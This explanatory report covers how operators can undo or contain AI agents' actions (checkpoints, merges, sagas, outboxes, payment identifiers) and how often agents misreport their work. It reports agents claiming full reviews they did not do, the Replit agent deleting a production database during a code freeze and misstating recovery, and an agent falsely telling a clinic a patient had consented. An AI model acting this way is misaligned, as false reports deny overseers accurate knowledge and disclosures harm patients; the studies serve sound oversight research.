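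Claude Code usually doesn't capture edits by subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts for part of a task. It also skips files that are links to other locations, and tells the user how many it skipped. Skipping links is a sensible precaution because, before version 2.1.216, a rewind could write or delete through them and change files elsewhere on the computer.

These checkpoints are also temporary. Claude Code keeps snapshots for only the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, and by default deletes them all about 30 days after the session last saved one. Anthropic tells users to keep using version control such as Git for permanent history. Developers who build their own agents must also turn checkpointing on before the session starts.

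Cline, another coding agent, saves more. According to the *Checkpoints* page of its documentation, it takes a snapshot of the project's files after every tool use, including shell commands. It stores the snapshots in a "shadow" Git repository, a hidden version history separate from the project's own. Amazon's coding agent Kiro also has a shadow repository for file changes, but the feature is experimental and users have to turn it on.

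| Change the agent made | Claude Code's rewind | Cline's restore |
|---|---|---|
| Edited a project file with its own tools | Restores it | Restores it |
| Changed a project file with a shell command | Usually does not restore it | Restores it |
| Deleted a table in a remote database | Does not restore it | Does not restore it |
| Deleted a cloud server or storage volume | Does not restore it | Does not restore it |

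The last two rows follow from the fact that these features save only files. Cline's documentation claims that with checkpoints, "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero", and recommends them to people who let the agent work without approval requests. That is reasonable for mistakes in the project's code, but it would be dangerous advice for an agent that also has the password to a production database. If the agent wrote and ran a script that emptied the database, restoring a checkpoint would undo the changes to the script but would not bring back the data.

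Rewinding a conversation does not restore files. Claude Code and Cline each have a separate option that returns to an earlier message but leaves the code as it is. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, explain that removing turns from a model's prompt undoes neither a file write nor a request to an outside service. They cite tests in which checkpoints from Crab, an experimental system that saves the state of files and running programs, restored local state where rewinding the chat had not.

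A partial rewind can also confuse the agent. If the user rewinds only the conversation, the agent loses its record of edits that are still on disk. If the user rewinds only the files, the conversation still describes edits that no longer exist. In either case, the agent should reread the files before it does anything else.

The server that runs the model can also retain data from abandoned work. To save time, some servers keep the model's intermediate calculations, known as the KV cache, from one request to the next. Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments by Zhang and Yang with seven families of openly available models. In 25 of 63 cases, calculations left over from an abandoned line of work changed a later decision, even though the text of that work was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed all 25. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly on servers that keep a session's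 state through a rollback, and users of commercial models often cannot check whether their server does this.

### Restoring without erasing later work

Restoring a good copy can still destroy whatever people have added since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files. An agent edited a file, and in some trials another edit followed before recovery. They compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit. The first restored the whole saved file. The second did so only if nothing had changed since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to remove the agent's changes and keep the later ones.

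| After the agent's edit | Put the whole file back | Put it back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Someone edited a different paragraph | Later work lost | File left alone for a person to decide | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| Someone edited the same line | Later work lost | File left alone for a person to decide | File left alone for a person to decide |

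All four versions of the file gave the same results. Restoring the whole file erased the later work in all eight trials that had any. The versions differed only in their characters and line endings, so the trials show how the methods work but don't estimate how often they succeed. A merge can also succeed and still leave a file that makes no sense. If an agent renames a function and a colleague then uses the new name elsewhere in the file, undoing the rename breaks the colleague's work even though the two edits are on different lines.

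Git's usual undo commands had similar problems. A commit saves a set of changes to a project's history, and a "soft reset" removes the latest commit while leaving the files as they are. This worked for an ordinary commit. When the agent's commit had completed a merge of two lines of work, the reset brought back the files but not the markers Git uses to recognize a merge in progress. When a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, the reset removed the colleague's commit from the branch instead of the agent's, though the colleague's file remained on disk. A simple guard that first checked whether the branch had moved since the agent's commit left both commits in place.

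Another test involved the staging area, where Git holds the changes that will go into the next commit. A developer can stage a file and then keep editing it, which leaves the staged version older than the one on disk. If an agent clears the staging area, adding the file again stages the newer version and doesn't restore the older one.

The SQLite database tool made each update permanent before returning a result, so a later ROLLBACK command had nothing to cancel. Waghmare and Sufi instead saved the old value before the update, then wrote it back only if the row still held the agent's value. This restored the row and preserved later changes to a different row. If someone had since changed the same row, the condition failed and the database kept the newer value.

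The experiments tested only later edits made one at a time, before the recovery began, so they do not show what happens if someone edits a file or row during the restore. On a busy system, the operator may have to block other people's changes for a few minutes or use conditional writes like the one in the SQLite test.

The same approach works for a whole database. In the example of the 300 customer records, the company can restore the snapshot from noon on 1 June as a second database, or open it as a branch, and look for records that are missing from production. Staff then set aside any that were properly deleted in the meantime and copy the rest back. This takes longer than replacing the production database with the snapshot, and somebody has to understand how the records relate to each other, but it keeps the ten days of work that a replacement would lose.

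### What the protection costs

Full copies are expensive, but most snapshot systems store only the data that has changed since the previous snapshot. Suppose a database holds 500 GB, about 5 GB of it changes every six hours, and storage costs $0.05 per GB each month:

| Snapshots every six hours | Number | Monthly cost as full copies | Monthly cost storing only changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept for 14 days | 56 | $1,400 | $39 |
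| Kept for 90 days | 360 | $9,000 | $115 |

If snapshots store only changes, keeping them for 90 days instead of 14 costs an extra $76 a month. If losing the data would cost $200,000, this is worthwhile when the chance of needing one of the older snapshots is above about 1 in 2,600 each month. But the snapshots share most of their data, so one fault can ruin many of them. A full copy in a separate account would protect against that for about $25 more a month.

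When an agent works quickly, the delay from making a backup matters more than the storage it uses. A full copy of the same database would take well over an hour, which is too long to wait before every command, but a snapshot that stores only changes may take seconds. Cline saves the project after every tool use and warns that this can be slow and take up a lot of space in very large projects. An operator can avoid most of the delay by taking an extra copy only before destructive actions.

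Keeping copies longer also preserves data that the operator may have a duty to erase. If a customer asks a company to delete her records, they may remain in its snapshots for another 90 days, and a restore could put them back into production. The company needs a list of such deletions, stored outside the database, so it can repeat them after a restore.

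## What can be done about effects that a backup does not reach?

A backup can restore only data that the operator controls. Suppose an agent emails 400 customers the wrong price, and the operator then restores the company's database from a backup made before the mailing. The customers still have the emails, but the database no longer shows that anyone sent them. Staff who answer the complaints may think the customers are mistaken.

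Restoring a backup does not undo payments, published secrets or changes in other companies' systems. A bank keeps its own record of every transfer, and a hotel keeps a room booked until somebody cancels it. If an agent posts an access key on a public website, other people can copy the key before the operator takes it down. The operator can try to offset such effects afterwards, or delay the actions until a person or a program has checked them.

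### Sagas and compensating actions

A compensating action, such as a refund, offsets an earlier effect without erasing it. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a recovery method they called a saga, which splits a task into steps that each take effect separately and pairs every step with a compensating action. Sagas suit long tasks that could keep data locked for hours if they ran as a single database transaction.

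Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, label the steps T₁, T₂ and so on, and their compensating actions C₁, C₂ and so on. If the fourth step fails, the program works backwards through the three completed ones:

T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄ (fails), C₃, C₂, C₁

A program undoes its steps in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For example, a program that has created a server and attached a disk to it may have to detach the disk before it can delete the server.

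Suppose a travel company's agent sells a customer a $1,000 trip, made up of a $400 hotel room and a $600 flight. It books the flight last and finds that there are no seats left. The amounts here are illustrative:

| Step | Compensating action | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Book the hotel | Cancel the room | A $50 cancellation fee |
| 2. Charge the customer's card | Refund $1,000 | A $30 processing fee, and a few days' wait for the customer |
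| 3. Email a confirmation | Email a correction | The customer has read the first email and may have acted on it |
| 4. Book the flight (fails) | None needed | Nothing |

The agent sends the correction, refunds the card and cancels the room, in that order. The company loses $80. If the customer has already bought a non-refundable concert ticket because of the confirmation, no step in the saga recovers the price of the ticket.

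A better order would have avoided most of this. The confirmation cannot be unsent, so it should go out only after everything else has succeeded. The order of the two bookings depends on how often each fails and what it costs to cancel. If the flight booking fails 10% of the time and costs $200 to cancel, while the hotel booking fails 2% of the time and costs $50 to cancel, the expected cancellation fees are:

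- Hotel first: 0.98 × 0.10 × $50 = $4.90
- Flight first: 0.90 × 0.02 × $200 = $3.60

Booking the flight first is slightly cheaper here, but if the flight cancellation fee were $300, it would cost $5.40 and it would be better to book the hotel first.

Compensating actions can also fail, for example because the hotel's website is down or the deadline for free cancellation has passed. Restate, which makes software for long-running programs, advises developers to make compensating actions safe to repeat and able to handle cases where the thing to be undone no longer exists. The program can then resend a cancellation request that got no reply without causing an error or cancelling something else. The agent also needs permission to compensate. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that permission for an action should include permission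 for its compensating action, since an agent that can book rooms but not cancel them cannot complete a saga.

Other people can see and use the results of each step before the saga finishes. While the agent holds the last hotel room, the hotel may turn away another customer, and cancelling the room later does not bring that customer back. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* also warns that when several agents work at once, reversing one agent's steps may require coordination with the others.

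### Who should plan the recovery?

SagaLLM applies sagas to groups of agents that work on one task. In Chang and Geng's main example, separate agents book flights, hotels and trains for a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a budget of $5,000. The software keeps a record, outside the models' conversations, of each booking, its cancellation terms and the other bookings that depend on it. If a flight falls through, the software can cancel the dependent hotel and train bookings, then request a new plan for the affected part of the trip. The user must approve the revised plan before booking resumes.

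Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four planning problems about a Thanksgiving dinner and a wedding, not on live bookings. Two of the problems included a disruption partway through. The comparison, made in March 2025, was with four models working alone. In one problem, a traffic accident at 1:00 pm tripled driving times to and from an airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan sent a driver to the airport, although he had arrived there 20 minutes before the alert. An agent that loses track of completed steps could also overlook a booking it needs to cancel.

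Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, but they also describe the plan from OpenAI's o1 as feasible. They present individual schedules rather than success rates over many runs. Compensation in these problems meant changing a timetable, with no fees and no other company involved. The results are a good argument for keeping a record of completed steps outside the conversation, but they don't show that SagaLLM can reliably cancel real bookings.

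According to Kang and colleagues, SagaLLM uses a language model to generate its compensating actions when it sets up the task. A mistake in one of these actions may therefore go unnoticed until the operator needs it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) proposes keeping recovery separate from the model. Its software logs the agent's calls and runs compensating actions that someone has declared in advance, using an extension to the MCP standard. The paper argues that a model planning its own recovery can take longer, reverse things unnecessarily, or leave effects in place because it hallucinates.

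Neither approach starts until something signals a failure. If an agent books a hotel in the wrong city, the booking succeeds and the saga continues. WSO2, the software company whose researchers developed RAC, acknowledges that RAC cannot detect such mistakes. It also says that RAC does not account for cancellation fees, so somebody still has to decide whether reversing a step is worth the fee.

### Drafts, delays and outboxes

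Holding back an effect avoids the need for compensation if someone finds the mistake before release. The simplest way is to have the agent save an email as a draft for a person to send. Some email services grant permission to draft and permission to send together, so the operator may have to remove the sending tool from the harness rather than rely on the agent's credential to prevent sending. Similarly, the travel company could reserve $1,000 on the customer's card and collect it only after booking the flight. Releasing the reserved money is usually simpler and cheaper than issuing a refund.

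Delayed sending holds a message for a set time, then sends it automatically. Gmail lets people take back an email for up to 30 seconds, which is long enough to notice a wrong address but of little use when an agent works unattended. An operator might delay a mass mailing by an hour. The delay helps only if a person or program checks the queue during that time, and it is unsuitable for urgent messages.

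An outbox, or staging buffer, collects all of a task's outside actions so that they can be checked together. *Cordon*, a system built by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), uses one. As the agent works, Cordon applies the agent's file changes to a shadow copy, which the agent can read as if the changes were real. It places messages and requests to outside services in the outbox and records where their contents came from. Before the task's results take effect, Cordon checks everything against the operator's rules and either releases the actions or discards them.

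The main example given for Cordon is an agent investigating an outage. The agent reads a log containing an access key, summarises the log, and prepares a message for the company's Slack channel. Each step is reasonable by itself. A filter that searches the message for the key could miss it if the summary rewrote it in another form, but Cordon's record connects the message to the log, so the check can stop the message.

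Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each ended in a harmful action unless something intervened. For comparison, they built simple versions of nine kinds of existing defence, such as sandboxes and output filters, and tried each one against five kinds of risk:

| Setup | Stopped in time | Noticed too late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Existing kinds of defence | 14 | 5 | 26 |
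| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

This is evidence that checking a whole task before release can prevent mistakes that separate checks miss. It does not show that Cordon would stop every mistake in practice, because Chen and colleagues wrote the workflows, the rival defences and Cordon's rules themselves. Only 18 workflows, covering two of the five kinds of risk, involved secrets leaving the system. The rest involved changes to sensitive files or mass deletions, which a good backup might also have reversed.

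It is also unclear how often Cordon would block a legitimate message. On ordinary tasks from two benchmarks, agents succeeded about as often with Cordon as without it (90.0% against 87.5% on one, and 100% in both cases on the other). But those tasks were not harmless versions of the 45 workflows, so they are weak evidence of how Cordon would treat legitimate messages that resemble a leak. When Chen and colleagues had every held action approved, the average time per workflow rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval, but a person who read the messages properly would take longer.

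Cordon can hold back only actions that pass through it and whose effects it can observe. An outbox also cannot supply a response that the agent needs for its next step. If a hotel issues a confirmation number only after accepting a booking, an agent that needs the number for a customer's itinerary cannot leave the booking in the outbox. The operator has to release the booking early and fall back on a saga if a later step fails.

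### When a restore repeats a payment

Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint can make it repeat an action that has already had an outside effect. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number and completes the transfer. It then contacts another service, receives a garbled reply and crashes. The harness restores it to a checkpoint before the transfer, so the agent has no record of having paid. It makes up a new reference number and pays again, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

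Banks and payment companies guard against repeated requests by having the sender attach a unique identifier to each one. The company stores the identifier with the result, and if the same identifier arrives again, it returns the stored result instead of paying again. This works when a program repeats the original request exactly. But a language model writes the request afresh after a restore, and small rounding differences in the hardware can change what it writes even with its randomness turned off. If the identifier changes, the bank treats the request as a new payment.

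Zheng and colleagues reproduced this with Claude Code, the openly available model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten runs that restored a checkpoint and in none of the ten that didn't. The researchers placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the experiment doesn't measure how often restores are badly timed. With only ten runs, the true rate of double payment under these conditions could be as low as about 70%.

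A survey of 12 agent frameworks and products found user reports of repeated or leftover effects in all of them, at least 45 in total. Users of CrewAI reported repeated emails, and users of n8n reported repeated charges. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. Some of the reports are less serious because they concern duplicate requests to the language model, which waste money but do not send or buy anything.

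The harness can prevent double payments by choosing the identifier itself and keeping a log of outside effects. The identifier should come from something that stays the same after a restore, such as "invoice-1042". The harness writes "pending" in the log before sending the payment and "complete" once the bank has replied. The log has to be stored outside the checkpoint, or the restore would erase it.

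| When the agent crashes | Log entry after the restore | What the harness does when the agent tries to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Before the harness sends the payment | None or "pending" | Sends it with the fixed identifier |
| After sending, but before the bank's reply arrives | "Pending" | Sends it again with the same identifier, so the bank does not pay twice |
| After the harness records the reply | "Complete" | Returns the saved reply without contacting the bank |

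In the second case, the log alone does not show whether the payment went through. If the bank does not support request identifiers, the harness should look up the transaction or ask a person. Similarly, after a crash, Cordon resends an action only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Companies may delete old identifiers, so an operator should check how long they last before retrying a payment days later.

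Some tasks have no invoice number to identify a repeated request. After a restore, an agent may pay Bob $500 a second time because its record of the first payment is gone, or because the user owes him two payments. ACRFence, a safeguard that Zheng and colleagues propose, uses a language model to compare the new request with the log, ignoring details that normally change, such as reference numbers and times. If the two requests mean the same thing, ACRFence returns the saved reply to the first request (a "replay"). If the recipient or amount is different, it blocks the new request and shows the earlier one. The agent can then continue only by explicitly starting a new branch of work (a "fork").

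Zheng and colleagues have not yet built or tested ACRFence. Its language model could misclassify a genuine second payment as a repeat, and the agent would then report a payment that nobody made. A fork does not reverse the original action. If the agent decides after a restore that the $500 should go to Alice, somebody still has to get the money back from Bob.

Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which an agent that crashed and resumed could carry out an action several times on one approval. Single-use approval codes did not prevent this, because the agent received a new code each time. The solution was to count how often each approval had been used and to store the count outside the agent's conversation.

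Even when no payment is repeated, a restore often leaves the original problem in place. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In 56, they judged that the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again after the restore. A language model classified the failures, and most of the runs were question-answering tasks, so the proportions may differ for agents that manage bookings or payments.

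### Restoring local and outside state together

*Planarian* (2026) describes a system that tries to reverse outside changes as part of a restore. Between tool calls, the system saves a "statepoint" of the agent's files and running programs. It also relays the agent's requests to outside services and records how to reverse those it supports. When the agent returns to a statepoint, Planarian restores the local files and sends compensating requests to the services. It then tells the agent which state it has returned to and how its earlier attempts turned out, so the agent is less likely to repeat a mistake it no longer remembers.

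The paper reports that this added little overhead in tasks such as coding, personal assistance and database management. But Planarian can reverse an outside change only if the service offers a suitable compensating action and that action succeeds. For example, a calendar service may let it delete a meeting the agent created. If the service rejects the deletion, the meeting may be missing from the agent's files but still be in the guests' calendars. The operator should treat such a restore as incomplete until somebody has checked the calendar itself.

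*Mnemosyne* (2026) describes a system that checks and repairs workflows written by AI. The system also pairs each restore with compensating actions, which it adds to the history without deleting the original entries. A repair may remove evidence of a problem only if it has solved the problem, so an agent cannot deal with a duplicate charge by deleting the record that revealed it.

Few systems offer even basic recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information from one session to the next and found that only 27 (6.2%) offered any kind of rollback. The review was not meant to be exhaustive, and research papers are a poor guide to commercial products. The figure also does not show how many of the 27 can reverse an effect outside the agent's own system.

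### Effects that only prevention can stop

Some compensating actions work well. An operator can cancel a published access key, which makes every copy useless, although this does not undo anything that somebody did with the key in the meantime. Others depend on the goodwill of a stranger, or offset only part of the harm:

| Effect | What the operator can do afterwards | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
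| Sending money to the wrong account | Ask the bank or recipient to return it | The whole loss, if the recipient has spent it or refuses |
| Selling shares by mistake | Buy them back | The difference in price |
| Emailing a confidential document | Ask the recipient to delete it | The recipient's knowledge of what it contained |
| Publishing customers' medical records | Take the page down | Copies that other people have made |
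| Telling a customer that a flight is cancelled | Send a correction | A missed flight, if the customer reads it too late |

Prevention is the only real safeguard against disclosing private information, making payments that a recipient can keep, and sending messages that people act on before a correction reaches them. Waghmare and Sufi put disclosing private information in their most serious class, R4. All these actions should wait for approval even if the agent is usually right. The operator can also withhold the means to cause the harm, for instance by giving the agent order numbers without medical details, or a payment card with a $200 limit.

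Sending in batches limits the damage from mistakes that get past approval. If the agent in the opening example had emailed 20 customers and waited a day before writing to the other 380, a complaint about the price could have stopped the rest of the mailing.

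## How often do agents report success that did not happen?

Sending a mailing in batches helps only if the operator finds out that the first batch went wrong. The operator often first hears how a task went from the agent's report at the end. If the agent wrongly reports that a cleanup removed only test files, the operator has no obvious reason to look for damage while it is still easy to repair.

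### Four ways a report can mislead

Two groups of researchers have collected many false reports: Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, and Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. The examples in this table come from their records:

| Problem | What happens | Example |
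|---|---|---|
| False success | The agent claims that the task is complete, but the state of the system shows that it is not | An agent reported "Done" after sending code to the wrong repository, so the proposed change it was supposed to update stayed the same |
| Overclaim | The agent reports work that its own records show it did not do | An agent claimed to have read 240 proofs in full after opening one |
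| Silence about a gap | The agent skips part of the job and does not mention it | An agent wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled" all 221 files of a program, but not that it had left 85 unopened |
| Claim beyond the evidence | The agent did a real check but concluded too much from it | An agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the main program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung |

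One report can contain several of these problems, and none requires intent to deceive. An agent that misread a test result may write the same false sentence as one whose training rewarded confident reports. Agents can also describe successful work inaccurately or report a failure honestly.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, an agent deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs the company SaaStr. Lemkin was building software with Replit, whose agent writes and runs programs from ordinary written requests. On 18 July he wrote on X that the agent had deleted the database during a code freeze he had declared, when nobody was supposed to change anything. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes his complaint that the agent "hid and lied about it" and claimed that the software's tests had passed. He discovered the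 problem when a batch job failed and he pressed the agent to explain. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page also lists fabricated test results and fake data.

In a follow-up post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent said a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but he then found that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reports instead that he recovered the data manually.

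Replit's documentation contradicted the agent. The Stack quotes a quick-start guide that says a rollback also reverses database changes, and Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* page now says that checkpoints save connected databases.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on 20 July that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". According to Fortune, he announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollbacks, and a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking their code. NDTV reports that he also said users can restore backups with one click, and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

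A false statement about recovery can make a reversible loss permanent. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have started over and let the saved version expire. The provider's list of restore points is better evidence than the agent's statement. Lemkin's word "lied" implies an intention that his posts cannot establish. The agent's claim, like the PocketOS agent's confession, may have been just text that fitted the conversation.

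### OverclaimBench

Smyth and colleagues built a test called OverclaimBench, which compares what agents report having read with what they actually opened. They gave twelve models five jobs:

- auditing the security of a billing service (100 files)
- reviewing the configuration of a company's cloud systems (100 files)
- deciding whether a payments program was ready for release (221 files)
- vetting mathematical proofs (240 files)
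- planning a software team's next round of work (519 documents).

The instructions also asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. Afterwards, a program searched the results of the agent's tool calls for text from each file. It counted a file as read if the agent or a subagent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file. If any file was unread, Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the final report falsely claimed a full review, admitted the gap, or did not mention it.

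Each model did every job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code, which left 1,140 runs. Agents left files unread in 774 of them (67.9%). This can be reasonable, since a targeted search may be enough for some files. But 622 of the 774 reports (80.4%) were misleading. Agents falsely claimed a full review in 409 reports and did not mention the unread files in 213. They disclosed the unread files in the other 152.

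| Model | Runs with unread files | False claim of a full review | Gap not mentioned | Gap admitted | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 44 | 31 | 3 | 96% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 34 | 22 | 3 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 28 | 46 | 8 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 42 | 15 | 10 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 | 85% |
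| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 48 | 14 | 13 | 83% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 42 | 5 | 10 | 82% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 76% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 39 | 1 | 13 | 75% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 35 | 5 | 20 | 67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 31 | 8 | 21 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 59% |

The ranking of the models depends on what counts as dishonest. Grok-4.6 made by far the fewest false claims but usually left the files it had skipped out of its reports. Claude Opus 5 always described how much it had read, but when it had skipped files, that description was false more than half the time. In one run, it reported reading all 221 files of the payments program, "not a sample", after opening 175.

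Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each job, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that read from every file. Most of this is due to unread files, since agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and only 1.8% of the others. A false claim makes the missed defects a worse problem because it removes the user's reason to look again. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more defects (76.8%), but their users knew the review was incomplete.

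Delegation had a mixed effect. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, half the runs had to use subagents and half were not allowed to:

| Result | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files read | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

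With subagents, the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 because far fewer reviews were incomplete. Smyth and colleagues instead emphasise the last row, which suggests that delegation made reporting worse. When something was missing, a user would have received almost no warning, possibly because the main agent does not know which files its subagents skipped.

OverclaimBench has only five jobs, all of which involve reading files rather than changing or deleting anything. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered the evidence because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in everyday work. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. The judge rated every incomplete run eight times and gave the same verdict each time for 91.1% of them, but it could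 still be making the same mistake repeatedly.

### Reports from real projects

Yang and colleagues, from Peking University and Microsoft, studied ordinary programming work using SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents in public projects. In a random sample of 435 work reports, they found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 (37.24%) and two or more in 100. They call a claim unfaithful if it is false or goes beyond what the agent's records support, so some of these claims may be true. But the share may be too low, because they could not settle every claim and kept reports with unsettled claims in the total.

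To learn what kinds of claims go wrong, they used a separate collection of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted or corrected:

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "All changes are in place", although part of the page still had its old text boxes |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
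| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for silence without a test that singled it out |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", although the health check was for an older version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit two categories. They may differ from those in the random sample because this collection contains only errors that somebody noticed.

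After a user challenged a claim, dealing with it took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.6 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. These figures exclude the time developers spent reading and thinking. They also exclude the harm from claims that nobody challenged, which may be greater if later work depends on them.

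Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the agent's earlier tool calls and their results. The detector follows checks based on the four kinds of claim in the table. For comparison, they gave the same model the same records and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
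| Share of unfaithful claims found (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Share of alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

An F1 score combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. Because both methods easily recognise most faithful claims, macro-F1 makes FaithDetector look better than its recall does. It missed about one in eight unfaithful claims. The researchers who designed FaithDetector also labelled the 2,356 claims used to test it. Those claims came from public projects, so its accuracy on private company systems is unknown.

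### Patients and robots

False completion claims also occur outside programming. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) turned 47 real patient advocacy cases into simulations. A patient advocate helps someone get care, for example by finding out which insurer pays for a walker and then ordering it. Fourteen models attempted each case three times. Reviewers who did not know the model or the result then read the final summaries. Of the 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) came from runs that had missed a required outcome.

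Claude Opus 5 was right in 88% of its completion claims and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 30%. The tool for closing a case prompted agents to link each claim to evidence, but they still made false claims. The 32% is approximate because the first two reviewers agreed only moderately when labeling the summaries (a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Agents also made false statements to outsiders. In one run, Claude Opus 5 booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic and gave the clinic the patient's date of birth and insurance number. It told the clinic that the patient had consented, but he had agreed only to contact with his primary care office. With a real patient, that disclosure would have been irreversible.

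In *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), agents controlled robot arms in 30 tasks, such as building a house from a picture. A program scored the physical result in simulation without telling the agent. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, claimed completion in 94.6% of its attempts, and 26.0% of those claims were false. Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, claimed completion in 91.8% of its attempts, and 21.8% of those claims were false. These models are newer than those in OverclaimBench, but the tasks differ too much to show whether reporting has improved.

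### What each percentage counts

These studies produced figures from about 20% to more than 80%, partly because they divide by different things:

| Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|
| 67.9% left files unread (OverclaimBench) | All runs |
| 80.4% misleading (OverclaimBench) | Runs with unread files |
| 37.24% with an unfaithful claim (Yang and colleagues) | Work reports, each with several claims |
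| 32% false (BABA-Bench) | Clear claims of completion |
| 26.0% false (RUIBench, Claude Code) | Claims of completion |
| 82.1% claimed as complete (RUIBench, Claude Code) | Failed attempts |

The two RUIBench figures count the same false claims as shares of different totals. Out of every 100 attempts, Claude Code succeeded in about 70 and failed in about 30. It claimed completion in about 95, including about 25 of the failures. Those 25 are 26% of its claims and 82% of its failures. If the agent failed half as often but still claimed completion in 82% of its failures, the false share of its claims would fall to about 13%.

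An operator who receives a completion claim needs to know how often such claims are false. That rate depends on how often the agent fails at the operator's own tasks, so it can't be taken from studies of robot arms or proof reviews. The share of failures that an agent reports as successes is a better measure of its reporting, but it also varies between tasks. The 22.58% from Tang and colleagues' session logs is the share of breakdowns between developers and agents that involved inaccurate self-reporting, which is different from both of these rates.

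### Possible causes

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards the appearance of success. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and a grader scores the results. If the grader relies on the final report, a confident false claim can score as high as finished work, and an honest admission of failure may score lower. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues cite a model trained to simulate tool results, which learned to add assurances of success. This raised its scores from an AI judge without making it more accurate.

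OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. Models may not have applied what they learned from impossible tasks to reading hundreds of files, which is tedious but possible. Smyth and colleagues also offer an explanation that does not depend on a grader accepting false reports. If the training tasks were so short that models always did the work they reported, training could not teach them the difference between finishing and claiming to have finished. They tested neither explanation.

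Lost context is probably not the main cause in these studies. The files for each OverclaimBench job fit in the context windows of all eight commercial models, and the largest set filled 76% of the smallest window. In BABA-Bench, the agent received an updated summary of its case after every action. Of the 1,053 unfinished cases there, 744 ended because the agent closed the case with required work still open, not because it ran out of time. Lost context could matter more in long sessions, where compaction may remove the record of what the agent skipped.

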